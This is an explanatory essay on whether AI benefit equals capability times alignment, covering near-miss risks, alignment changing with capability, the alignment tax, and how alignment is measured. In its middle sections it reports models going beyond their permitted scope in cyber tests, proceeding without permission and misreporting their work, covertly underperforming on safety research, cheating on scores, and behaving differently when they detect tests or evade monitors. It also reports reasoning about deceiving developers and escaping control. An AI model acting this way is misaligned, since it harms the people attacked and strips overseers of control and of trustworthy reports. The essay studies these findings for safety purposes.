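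Similar mistakes happen between people. In 2016 an aide to John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, asked the IT staff about a suspicious email. One of them replied that it was "a legitimate email", having meant to type "illegitimate", and hackers got into Podesta's account. A gibberish reply would have done no harm. Tomasik's other example is the Buddhist practice of freeing captive animals. It has led traders to trap animals so that people can pay to release them, a trade that wouldn't exist if nobody cared about animals.

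Whether a near miss contradicts the product depends on what A measures. If A is the share of human values that the system's goal describes correctly, SignFlip has an A of 1 and a terrible outcome, so no formula that rises with A can be right. If A is a cosine, SignFlip scores −1, and the signed product gives the correct answer. MisconfiguredMinds is harder to reconcile with the product. Such an AI could agree with us about nearly every ordinary outcome, so a correlation over those outcomes would be close to 1. But it disagrees with us about a strange outcome that nobody thought to include, and it brings that outcome about.

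Tomasik thinks the risk of a near miss first rises and then falls as people do more alignment research. With no research, AI ends up with an unrelated goal, which is not a near miss. With perfect research, AI ends up with the right goal. The risk peaks somewhere in between. Suppose, using invented numbers, that full success is worth 100, an unrelated goal 0 and a near miss −300. A little research might give a 20% chance of success and a 30% chance of a near miss, for an expected value of 20 − 90 = −70. A lot of research might change those chances to 80% and 10%, for an expected value of 80 − 30 = +50. Since the expected value with no research is 0, a little research is worse than none in this example, but a lot is much better.

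Tomasik also gives a rough calculation for people who mainly want to prevent suffering. Suppose the future will, by default, contain a millionth of the suffering it could contain. An AI that successfully opposes suffering can remove only that millionth, while one with a flipped sign could add nearly all the rest. Giving an AI this value is therefore harmful in expectation if the chance of a flip is greater than one in a million. The reverse is true for someone who wants to create something rare, such as happiness, because a flipped AI could remove only the little that would otherwise exist. He calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim that it settles the matter.

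There are several good replies, some of them his. Simple sign errors are among the easier mistakes to prevent, since independent teams can specify the goal separately and compare their versions, and computers can correct errors in memory. An AI with an unrelated goal might also cause suffering. A paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering minds because this helped it make paperclips, and it would have no reason to limit their suffering, whereas the AI in MisconfiguredMinds might at least know to avoid the worst agonies. A near-miss AI could also misunderstand what a mind is and create fewer of them. Even perfect alignment doesn't rule out suffering if the values are indifferent to it, as *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues.

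Another reply is that if alignment failed, the AI's values would usually be far from human ones. If most failures lead to human extinction and a universe filled with something alien to us, near misses are too rare to change the overall calculation. An objection to this reply is that developers are aiming at human values, so failures should cluster near them, where an AI might keep people alive but deny them something that makes life worth living. Nobody has evidence on how such failures would be distributed. The forum post *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* raises a similar concern about existential risk in general, so the worry isn't confined to people who give suffering special weight.

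The argument seems to show that benefit needn't rise steadily with alignment, at least when alignment means how much of the goal is right. It's a much weaker reason to do less alignment work, because we don't know which side of the peak we are on, and most people also care about what success would bring. Tomasik suggests that people who worry about near misses should work specifically on preventing them, for instance by keeping AI designs well away from any in which a small error leads to something worse than extinction. In the canteen, that would mean storing allergies in a file that the software can use only to remove dishes from the menu.

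## Does alignment stay the same as capability grows?

Raising an AI system's capability may also change its alignment, though people usually read V = C × A as if a developer could raise one factor without changing the other. If the canteen replaced its scheduling software with a version five times as capable, the benefit would be five times as large only if the alignment stayed the same. It might not, because the new version would be a different system with different training.

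If alignment depends on capability, the formula becomes

V = C × A(C)

where A(C) is the alignment that a system of capability C turns out to have.

### How benefit changes when both factors move

For a small increase in capability, benefit changes by A + C × A′ per unit, where A′ is the slope of alignment against capability. The plain product includes only the A. If alignment falls, the other term is negative, and more capability lowers benefit once alignment falls by a larger percentage than capability rises. (This rule is for small steps. When capability doubles, alignment has to more than halve before benefit drops.)

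The table compares two invented formulas for how alignment (A) changes with capability (C). Alignment falls as capability grows in the first, A = 1/(1 + (C/10)²), and rises in the second, A = C/(C + 10).

| C | Falling alignment | Benefit | Rising alignment | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 5 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.67 | 13.3 |
| 40 | 0.06 | 2.35 | 0.80 | 32 |

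On the falling alignment curve, benefit peaks at C = 10, where alignment is 0.5. A developer who measured alignment there and assumed it would stay the same would expect a benefit of 20 at C = 40 but get 2.35. The signed product is lower on the same curve, at 3 when C = 5, 0 when C = 10 and −12 when C = 20.

Benefit can still grow when alignment falls. If alignment lost a tenth of its value each time capability doubled, benefit would grow by 80% per doubling, because 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

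When alignment rises, benefit grows faster than capability. Between C = 10 and C = 40, capability quadruples and benefit grows 6.4 times. The extra growth fades because alignment can't go above 1, and by C = 100 benefit grows almost in proportion to capability.

If failures do harm, rising alignment may not be enough to prevent a net loss. In the benefit-minus-harm model, a system needs an alignment of C/(C + 5) to break even, and an alignment that rises as C/(C + 10) is always below that. At C = 40, the net benefit is −32, while the plain product gives 32.

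### Why alignment might fall

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* gives three broad reasons for this increase. The only one about alignment itself is that more capable systems may be more likely to become egregiously misaligned, meaning that they strategically deceive their developers and work against them without anyone noticing or training it out of them.

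Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, which developers can check for signs of trouble. More capable models can probably do more reasoning that never appears in the text, and a future design might pass internal numbers from step to step instead of words. Redwood Research also expects more of models' capability to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which it thinks makes misalignment more likely.

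The other reasons would increase the risk even if A stayed the same. People give capable systems more work, more access and less supervision because this is productive. Capable systems are also better at doing damage, whether by quietly sabotaging research during normal use or by escaping their developer's control.

We can separate the two effects by writing

risk = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe, given misalignment)

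Alignment affects the first probability, while access and power affect the second.

The post also gives rough guesses of the total risk, assuming the developer makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. For AI that makes AI research three times as fast, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI taking over. The figure is 5% for AI that makes research ten times as fast, and 25% for AI just capable enough to do all the research without people. The post calls these numbers very uncertain.

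We can't work out A(C) from these figures, because each combines the chance of misalignment with the chance of catastrophe given misalignment. A rise from 0.25% to 5% could mean that the first went from 5% to 20% and the second from 5% to 25%. But alignment could also have stayed the same, with the chance of misalignment still at 5% and the chance of catastrophe given misalignment rising from 5% to 100%.

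Redwood Research thinks the chance of egregious misalignment will probably pass 5% well before the overall risk passes 3%, because early systems will lack the power and access to do much with bad aims. If so, alignment could decline for a while with little visible damage. This prediction is weaker if chains of thought stay readable, because misalignment might then become plausible only in systems that are already very capable.

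Capability can also grow without a change to the model, for example when developers organise several AI agents into a team. Anthropic summarises research in which such teams produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents did. The falling curve describes this trade-off, although here it comes from how the agents work together.

### Why alignment might rise

A more capable system may better understand what people want. If the canteen manager tells the software to use up the fish by Friday, a weak program might put fish in every dish. A stronger one would interpret the instruction as the manager intended. Such misunderstandings should become less common as capability grows, but a system that understands an instruction may still not be motivated to follow it.

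The computer scientist Boaz Barak goes further in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* and argues that safety and alignment are themselves capabilities, which improve when developers put more resources into them. As people use AI for more important work, they should be willing to pay for more safety. Barak wants systems to follow the clear parts of their specifications exactly, and elsewhere to do what ordinary people would find reasonable. By that standard, putting fish in the dessert is a failure of alignment as well as of understanding.

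Barak's first thesis is that the problem won't take care of itself, because markets and institutions take time to adapt and the technical work takes time too. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights. Everyone involved had a strong interest in safety, yet deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall about a hundredfold. That is a halving every seven and a half years, and Barak expects AI to change far more quickly. Aviation also had a single outcome to track, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI has many uses and can go wrong differently in each.

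If Barak is right, A depends on effort as well as capability. A simple way to write this is

A = m/(m + d)

where m is the amount of alignment work and d is how hard the system is to align. If m stays at 1 and d is (C/10)², we get the falling curve from the table. Keeping alignment at 0.5 as C rises from 10 to 40 would take 16 times as much alignment work. With only four times as much, in proportion to capability, alignment would drop to 0.2, though benefit would still rise from 5 to 8.

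So the plain product with a constant A applies when alignment work keeps up with the difficulty. Barak recommends that developers always devote a fixed and sufficiently high share of their computing to safety research, monitoring and mitigation. In this example, a fixed share would hold alignment steady only if total computing grew as fast as the difficulty.

### The alignment tax

The alignment tax is the extra money or time spent, or the performance lost, to make a system aligned. When the tax is lost performance, we can use the product model to calculate how much is worth giving up. Suppose a developer could build a system with C = 10 and A = 0.5, for a benefit of 5, or raise A to 0.9 by giving up a fraction t of the capability. The second option's benefit would be 10 × (1 − t) × 0.9, which is more than 5 as long as t is below about 44%.

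The tax is negative if alignment work makes a system more capable, as supporters of the idea think RLHF does. With t = −0.1, the developer gets C = 11 and a benefit of 9.9. The supporters' other main example is rewarding a model for each good step of its reasoning. They credit this method for OpenAI's o1 models, which were better at both solving hard problems and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its safety rules). But in its public documents on o1, OpenAI neither confirms nor denies using the method.

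The supporters' practical argument is that companies will build more capable AI anyway, and will adopt a safety method without needing to be persuaded if it also makes their products better.

Critics have raised several objections, some of them about what to count as a drawback of alignment. Thinking through the consequences of each action will probably improve an agent's performance enough to justify the time it takes, but also checking whether the action is ethical still adds a little time. Similarly, alignment work may improve capability, but a company still gives up some capability if spending the same money elsewhere would have improved it more.

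Others doubt that comparing a raw language model with a tuned one tests for an alignment tax, meaning a loss of capability caused by making a model aligned. A raw model that ignores instructions is useless and misaligned for the same reason, so training it to follow them improves both its usefulness and its alignment. A real tax would be more like having to choose between a raw model that sometimes writes brilliant code with a deliberate back door and an aligned model that reliably writes mediocre code without one.

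A more serious worry is that RLHF may hide failures instead of removing them, because it teaches models to avoid actions that people recognise as bad. Measured alignment would then rise while actual alignment stayed the same. Even if alignment work makes the average system more useful, the easiest powerful system to build may still be dangerous. Supporters accept that last point, and they don't expect RLHF to be enough for much stronger systems.

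Another objection is that, in the long run, an agent with its own goal should achieve less of it if it must also serve somebody else's. Supporters propose building agents whose own goals include other people's welfare, so that no second goal gets in the way. It remains an open question whether anyone can build such an agent.

A negative alignment tax means that alignment work increases capability. Even that wouldn't show that A(C) rises, because A(C) describes how alignment changes when capability increases for any reason, such as a larger model or longer training.

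### Using capable systems to do the alignment work

Capability could still improve alignment indirectly if capable systems can do alignment research. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, as part of an Anthropic fellowship programme. They chose ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, and gave each one to a team of five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

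The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them on small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about half an hour on a single chip, and a team could work for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results on three to five benchmarks. The rules forbade copying a stronger model's behaviour, and a method failed if it clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

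For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small by commercial standards.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150, so luck inflates it.

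The study also gives some evidence of an alignment tax. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, and the capability check could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But a drop in every case is hard to dismiss as noise, even though several cases shared a starting model. General knowledge scores held steady or improved in eight cases, and mathematics scores did in seven. The drop in instruction following is awkward because many people consider following instructions part of alignment.

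In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only some of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is an encouraging sign that each generation could help to align the next. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, so the test provides little evidence about whether a weak system could align a much stronger one.

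The agents could work only on failures that people already knew how to measure. Some failures may appear only when a system works for days, so each test of a fix would also take days. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. In the formula A = m/(m + d), automated researchers could increase m very quickly for known failures while unknown failures increased d. The agents also needed a monitor, which caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, an agent reran the same method in the hope of a lucky score.

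### Comparing one generation of models with the next

Ideally we'd plot alignment against capability for many generations of models, using the same test for all of them. Nobody seems to have published such a plot for the most capable systems, but several comparisons from 2026 cover parts of it.

The largest apparent drop in alignment comes from tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that, in simulations with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The still older GPT-5.5 completed none, though it had a smaller set of tests. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that such attacks became substantially less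 frequent when AISI made the scope more explicit.

If we measured alignment as the share of runs without such an attack, it would have fallen from 0.94 to 0.71. Benefit, calculated as capability times alignment, would still have increased if capability rose by more than about a third.

But a completion rate depends on both willingness and ability. AISI also has a hardened practice network that models are explicitly told to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Suppose both models had tried to leave the permitted scope in 30% of runs, and Astra had succeeded in 97% of its attempts and Sol in 21%. The completion rates would be about the same as those AISI found, even though the models had the same aims. AISI did find more unauthorised activity of several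 kinds from Astra, so Astra may well be more willing than Sol, but the completion rate can't show by how much.

However, Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model ever did. The automated reply was to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as permission. AISI warns that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs that it was in a simulation.

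OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. It reports that Astra had about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. Both findings could be right, because a model can behave better in everyday coding and worse in a security test. The number of flags also depends on what monitors can see, and OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop in flags may therefore be because misbehaviour was harder to detect.

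New kinds of failure can also appear. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi reports that OpenAI found Astra did weaker work on tasks framed as safety research, and that Sol hadn't done this. An average over old tests wouldn't show such a change.

OpenAI did not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a model that gave up less easily on difficult tasks, but sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. Persistence that helps a model get past a technical fault can also lead it to ignore a person's refusal. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of "a trade-off" between safety and other qualities.

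The company then released GPT-6.2 Astra. It broke into AISI's practice network in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI found the two similar on most alignment tests, though the newer model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. This is close to the product model's assumption that capability rises while alignment stays nearly the same. But in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the challenge to get harder and the tests to become more misleading.

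Shelving GPT-6.1 also affects the comparison. If developers hold back the models that do badly on alignment tests, alignment scores will decline less across the released models than across all the models they trained, or won't decline.

Longer series show no steady trend. AISI counted how often models cheated on its hacking tasks, whose rules limit how models are meant to solve them. According to The Decoder, the rates for three successive OpenAI models were 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6%. The first figure comes from 475 runs, so its margin of error is about 3 points either way, and the three models may not differ at all. Of two Anthropic models, the more capable one, Claude Mythos Preview, cheated in 7.8% of runs and the other in 9.1%.

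The developer may matter as much as the level of capability. AISI reviewed 122 test runs after agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and found 19 actions beyond the permitted scope. It attributes 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5, in nine of its 43 runs, and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, in one of its 35 runs. The numbers are small and the actions weren't all separate incidents, but both models date from mid-2026, so a gap this wide is hard to explain by capability alone.

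Alignment doesn't seem to be a function of capability alone, because it also depends on how a developer trains the model and what the model is doing when it's measured. Two equally capable systems can differ in alignment, and one system can be well aligned in coding but poorly aligned in a security test. Writing alignment as A(C) is still a useful warning against assuming that alignment stays fixed, but we can't use the formula to predict the next model's alignment from its capability.

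Safeguards are also separate from alignment. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported in December 2025 that the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, a roughly 40-fold increase (*Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). This makes misuse harder but doesn't show that the model's own aims are any better.

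A higher risk rating from Anthropic does not necessarily mean that alignment has fallen. In July, Anthropic reported that alignment had improved again with Claude Opus 5, according to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*. By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from the company's previous rating of "very low". The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

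However, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, including break-ins by Claude models at three outside organisations. The company had become less sure of its earlier judgement, which is different from finding that the newest model had worse aims. The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also combines what models could do covertly, known and unknown misalignment, and how well safeguards would contain the harm. The report lists as a limitation that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, in which case A(C) could fall sharply without any sign of this in earlier models.

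Anthropic reviewed those incidents and found that a pattern it calls biased reasoning had decreased over time across its released models. It suspects better training is the reason. But it admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, much like the situation OpenAI's agents faced in July.

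Comparisons of this kind may be getting harder to trust, because newer models are better at detecting tests. Anthropic's reviewers look inside a model for signs that it treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewers found such signs in 32% of audit transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2.

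Suppose a model misbehaves on 10% of tasks that it believes are real and never on those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 32% of tests, its measured misbehaviour rate is 6.8%. If its successor has the same aims but recognises 43%, the measured rate falls to 5.7%, and alignment appears to have improved. Tests could also overstate misbehaviour, if a model misbehaves more when it thinks nothing is at stake. cheema complains that Anthropic publishes little about the direction or size of this bias in Mythos 5.2, so outsiders can't correct for it.

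## Can alignment be measured on a scale that allows multiplication?

Even if no model could recognise a test, we would still have to decide what an alignment test should check, and researchers disagree about that. Multiplying an alignment score by capability also makes sense only if "twice as aligned" means something on that score's scale, and few of the scores researchers use meet this condition.

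### Aligned with what?

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, their expressed intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values (what the system morally ought to do, as an individual or a society sees it).

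Software can be aligned with a person's instructions, intentions, purchases or interests, or with a moral principle, and these can require different actions. Suppose a canteen manager tells the scheduling software to shorten the queue at noon. Software that follows the literal instruction could lock the doors just before noon, while software that follows the manager's intention would speed up the service. Software guided by what customers buy might serve chips every day, while software guided by their interests would serve more vegetables. Software that follows a moral principle might reject the fastest schedule because it gives the kitchen staff no break.

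Gabriel objects to each option. An AI that takes instructions literally can produce results nobody wanted, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. Intentions can be misinformed or malicious. Preferences are hard to infer from behaviour because many different goals would explain the same behaviour, and because people rarely face emergencies, which leaves little evidence of what they would want in one. People also want things that harm them, and those who have had hard lives may have learned to want too little. Someone who wishes to hurt another person may still wish it when better informed. Stealing may be in a person's interest, but that doesn't entitle them to steal. Aligning AI with values avoids some of these problems but leaves open whose values count and who chooses them.

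The calculated benefit depends on what alignment is measured against. For example, software that serves chips every day might have an alignment of 0.9 with customers' revealed preferences and 0.3 with their interests. If its capability is 10, the same software has a benefit of 9 by the first measure and 3 by the second.

Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) write in *Position* that researchers also disagree about what they are trying to align. Some want a model's behaviour on particular tasks to match what the developer intends. Others want to align a system within its social setting, so a recommender that maximises clicks exactly as its designers wished can still be misaligned if it makes people more polarised. A third group cares about what a very capable future system would try to bring about, including whether it would try to take over.

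These ideals can conflict. For example, a researcher who cares about reliability could count training a model to make fewer things up as a gain in alignment, while one who worries about takeover could count it as a gain in capability.

LaCroix starts from the principal–agent problem in economics, which arises when one person delegates work to another who may have different aims or know things the first person doesn't. Misalignment can then arise along three axes. On the objectives axis, the canteen's score may be a poor proxy for a good lunch. On the information axis, the manager may be unable to check why the software chose a schedule. On the principals axis, the catering company, the customers and the kitchen staff may want different things, so a score has to be a score for someone. (Whether a system that serves its principal well also does good for everybody else is a further question.)

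Fixing a problem on one axis doesn't fix problems on the others, though they can make each other worse. LaCroix gives the example of policing software trained on biased arrest records. The records are a poor proxy for crime, they hide the bias from the people who rely on the software, and the communities the software affects most have the least power to correct it.

Getting a single A from three axes means combining them, and the result depends on the method. If a system scored 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its alignment would be 0.53 if we average the scores, 0.2 if we take the lowest score, and 0.09 if we multiply them. The information axis is also an awkward fit for A, because poor information makes a system's alignment hard to know without lowering it. Software that pursues exactly what the manager wants, for reasons nobody can check, has high alignment on the definition used so far.

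*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, drawn from papers up to 2024 that cite four influential works, including the one on InstructGPT. It found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, yet 90% treated values as measurable. It also found that 82% used preferences to represent values, and 91% didn't refer to any specific group whose values the AI should follow.

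The percentages are less precise than they look. Two of the reviewers read each paper, and they agreed only 75% of the time on whether it defined value. They averaged 0.22 on a measure that corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed 89% of the time on whether a paper treated values as measurable, with a corrected score of 0.54. Smart and colleagues are also openly critical of the field. Still, the first of the percentages would have to be a large overestimate for most of these papers to have described what they were measuring.

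### Why multiplication needs a ratio scale

Scores differ in how much information they carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, differences also mean something, but the zero is arbitrary, so 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as weight, has a zero that means none of the quantity, so "twice as much" makes sense.

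Suppose system X has capability 8 and alignment 0.5, and system Y has capability 5 and alignment 0.7. Under the product model, X's benefit is 4.0 and Y's is 3.5. But if the alignment scores are only ordinal, any other numbers in the same order are just as good, so we can square them. X's alignment becomes 0.25 and Y's becomes 0.49. Y is still the better aligned system, but now it also has the greater benefit, 2.45 to X's 2.0.

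This happens because ranking two systems by capability times alignment depends on the ratios between their scores. X has 1.6 times Y's capability and Y has 1.4 times X's alignment, so X has the higher product. Squaring the alignment scores raises Y's advantage from 1.4 to 1.96, which is more than 1.6, so Y then ranks higher.

An interval scale isn't enough either. Moving the zero up by 0.2 keeps the difference between the two systems' alignments the same, but the alignments become 0.3 and 0.5, and Y wins by 2.5 to 2.4. The signed product also moves the zero, so it matters a lot where the harmless midpoint lies. On a ratio scale, only the unit is left to choose, and changing it multiplies both results by the same number, so the ranking can't change.

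Capability needs a ratio scale too. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave chat models a capability score that combines a dozen benchmarks, with zero at the group's average. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the smaller Llama-2 7B scored −1.86. The score works well for the comparisons the researchers intended. But multiplying Llama's score by an alignment of 0.2 gives −0.37, and multiplying it by 0.9 gives −1.67, so better alignment seems to make the model worse.

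Some definitions of alignment give a ratio scale. For example, the probability that a system pursues the intended goal has a real zero, and 0.8 is twice 0.4. But this probability is hard to estimate. A test can measure how often a model misbehaves on the tasks in the test, but that rate applies to other tasks only if the model behaves the same way on them. A model that can detect tests may behave differently outside them.

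### What rankings alone can show

Perhaps we could do without numerical scores and ask people which of two systems did more good. In 1964, Duncan Luce and John Tukey worked out how much we can learn from such rankings, in a theory called conjoint measurement. Someone ranks combinations of two factors, here capability and alignment, by their results. If the ranking meets certain conditions, we can assign each factor a scale so that adding the two values reproduces the ranking. With enough combinations, the ranking determines both scales, except for their zero points and a shared unit.

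One condition is independence, which means that if better alignment improves the result at one level of capability, it must do so at every level. The same must hold for greater capability across levels of alignment.

Another condition is double cancellation. Suppose a weak, fairly aligned system does more good than a medium, poorly aligned one, and a medium, well-aligned system does more good than a strong, fairly aligned one. Then a weak, well-aligned system has to do more good than a strong, poorly aligned one. If each system's benefit is written as a sum of two scores and the two inequalities are added, the scores for "medium" and "fairly aligned" appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves this third comparison.

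But a ranking that fits a sum fits a product equally well. If both factors are positive,

log(C × A) = log C + log A

and taking logarithms never changes an order. The four test systems have products of 9, 2, 1.8 and 0.4. Adding the (base-10) logarithms of their factors gives 0.95, 0.30, 0.26 and −0.40, which is the same ranking. So if we may choose the scales afterwards, no ranking can tell the plain product from a sum, however many systems it includes. The two-by-two test of capability and alignment faces the same limit unless it measures how much good each system does.

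Rankings can still detect a signed product, because under it the effect of more capability can reverse with alignment. Going from C = 2 to C = 10 improves the result at A = 0.9 and worsens it at A = 0.2. No sum can produce this reversal, whatever scales we choose, and neither can a product of positive factors. Rankings could also reveal a true zero, because under the product all systems with zero alignment tie, however capable they are, whereas under a sum the more capable one ranks higher.

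To find out whether making a badly aligned system more capable does harm, we only need people who can say which of two outcomes is worse. We don't need a ratio scale for alignment, or even to know whether the scores 0.9 and 0.2 are right.

### Defining alignment as benefit per unit of capability

There is a quick way to get a scale that multiplies correctly, which is to define alignment as

A = V / C

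If alignment is defined as benefit divided by capability, the product model is true by definition and predicts nothing. A system with a capability of 10 that does 60 units of damage gets an alignment of −6.

Nobody seems to define alignment exactly this way, but some definitions come close. Jha and colleagues describe a view on which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of "the maximally competent outputs". On this view, a scheduler whose only goal is to arrange good lunches is misaligned if it plans poorly. Suppose poor planning halves its capability from 10 to 5, and we also lower its alignment from 1 to 0.5 because the lunches are half as good as they could be. The product falls from 10 to 2.5, although the software has only one fault.

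A quantity defined as a ratio can still be useful. An electrician can define a wire's resistance as voltage divided by current, but this definition predicts nothing. Ohm's law is the testable claim that the ratio stays the same when the voltage changes, which is false for some components.

The product model would become informative in the same way if benefit per unit of capability stayed constant as capability grew. But for the canteen software that speeds up service too far, the gain per unit of distance falls from 11 at c = 1 to −3 at c = 15.

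An alignment score has to be based on something other than the benefit it is supposed to predict, such as the system's behaviour on separate tests or evidence of its internal goals. Otherwise the prediction is circular.

### What existing measures score

Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, have language models judge one another. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of criteria for a value such as kindness. Two models then answer the same question, and a third model decides which answer fits the constitution better or calls a tie. The models that answer never see the constitution, and the judge doesn't know who wrote which answer. From about 30,000 comparisons, the method works out a share for each model, and the shares add up to 1. A judge's opinion counts for more if its own share is high, on the assumption that kind models are better judges of kindness. (Chang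 and colleagues admit that this may fail for other traits, since a plainspoken model may be no better at judging plain speech.)

Suppose the models took turns as judge, and each judge picked as its successor the model whose answer it thought best. A model's share is the fraction of the time that it would spend as judge. A share has a true zero, so it looks suitable for multiplication. But the published results are Elo ratings, a scale best known from chess:

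rating = 1500 + 400 × log₁₀(number of models × share)

Whether we multiply capability by a rating or by a share can change which model has the higher product. In one experiment, Chang and colleagues compared six small models on a constitution about being loving. Llama 3.1 8B scored 1426, and a version that other researchers had trained on that constitution scored 1573. These ratings convert to shares of about 11% and 25%, so the trained version is 2.3 times as aligned by share but 1.1 times as aligned by rating. If the original were 1.5 times as capable as the trained version, it would have the higher product using ratings and the lower one using shares.

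Shares are the better choice, but they depend on how often judges prefer a model's answers, so they don't measure how kind it is. A model that is only slightly kinder than the others could win most comparisons and get a much larger share. If every model became kinder by the same amount, the shares might not change. A share also can't fall below zero, so a cruel model would get a small positive score.

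The scores also change with the questions. Claude 4 Sonnet scored higher than Grok 4 on kindness (1530 to 1468) when the questions came from the forum AskReddit, but lower (1460 to 1559) when they were ones that volunteers had put to chatbots. When the researchers gave five models five different personas to adopt, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the model for 21%, so a score describes a model together with its instructions. Because the method averages over situations, a rare catastrophe would barely change a score.

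For *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) had 112 people in seven countries rate 56 values from −2 to 2, according to how far an AI assistant should align with each one in a setting such as healthcare. Five language models, all now old, did the same. The people and the models disagreed on values such as "National Security", which people often endorsed and the models largely rejected. The best model's "alignment rate" was 0.529.

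The rate is an F1 score, which measures overlap on one type of answer, so it doesn't show agreement on about half of the values. Suppose a person and a model both accept 46 of the values and both reject 2, and each rejects 4 that the other accepts. They match on 48 out of 56, or 86%. The F1 score is 0.92 if acceptance is the answer of interest and 0.33 if rejection is. With C = 10, the same answers could therefore give a benefit of 9.2, 8.6 or 3.3, depending on the measure used.

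Shen and colleagues also report the average distance between the two sets of ratings, after converting them to a scale from 0 to 1. This loses less information, but it assumes that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is as large as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". It also has no useful zero. If alignment is one minus the distance, a model that answered "neutral" to everything would score at least 0.5, because "neutral" is never more than 0.5 away from any other rating. Every value also has the same weight, so tidiness counts as much as honesty. The study had an average of only four people for each of its 28 combinations of country and setting.

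The measure in *Measuring Value Alignment* runs from −1 to 1, so it seems suited to a product that can be positive or negative. It is the average amount by which things get better or worse, by the standard of some value, at each step an agent takes while obeying a rule. In the paper's example, a car that always drives slowly stays safe throughout, so its safety never changes and the rule's alignment with safety is 0. A rule that lets the car drive fast when it's safe to do so can lead to an accident, and scores about −0.22.

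The scale ranks the rules in the right order, but the safest rule scores zero, so multiplying its score by capability would give it a benefit of zero. Zero on this scale means that nothing changed, not that the rule has no alignment. The paper compares rules by subtracting one score from another, which suits such a scale much better. It also acknowledges that the measure still lacks empirical validation.

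Levine (2026), one of the researchers behind EigenBench, raises a more basic objection in the talk *Measuring AI Values*. Values have many dimensions, and Levine calls it "a category error" to collapse them into a single weighted sum, because the weights set how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. In the canteen's score, for example, extra meals made up for miserable customers. Gabriel makes a related point about rights, which many moral theories treat as limits on what anyone may do to a person, whatever the total benefit.

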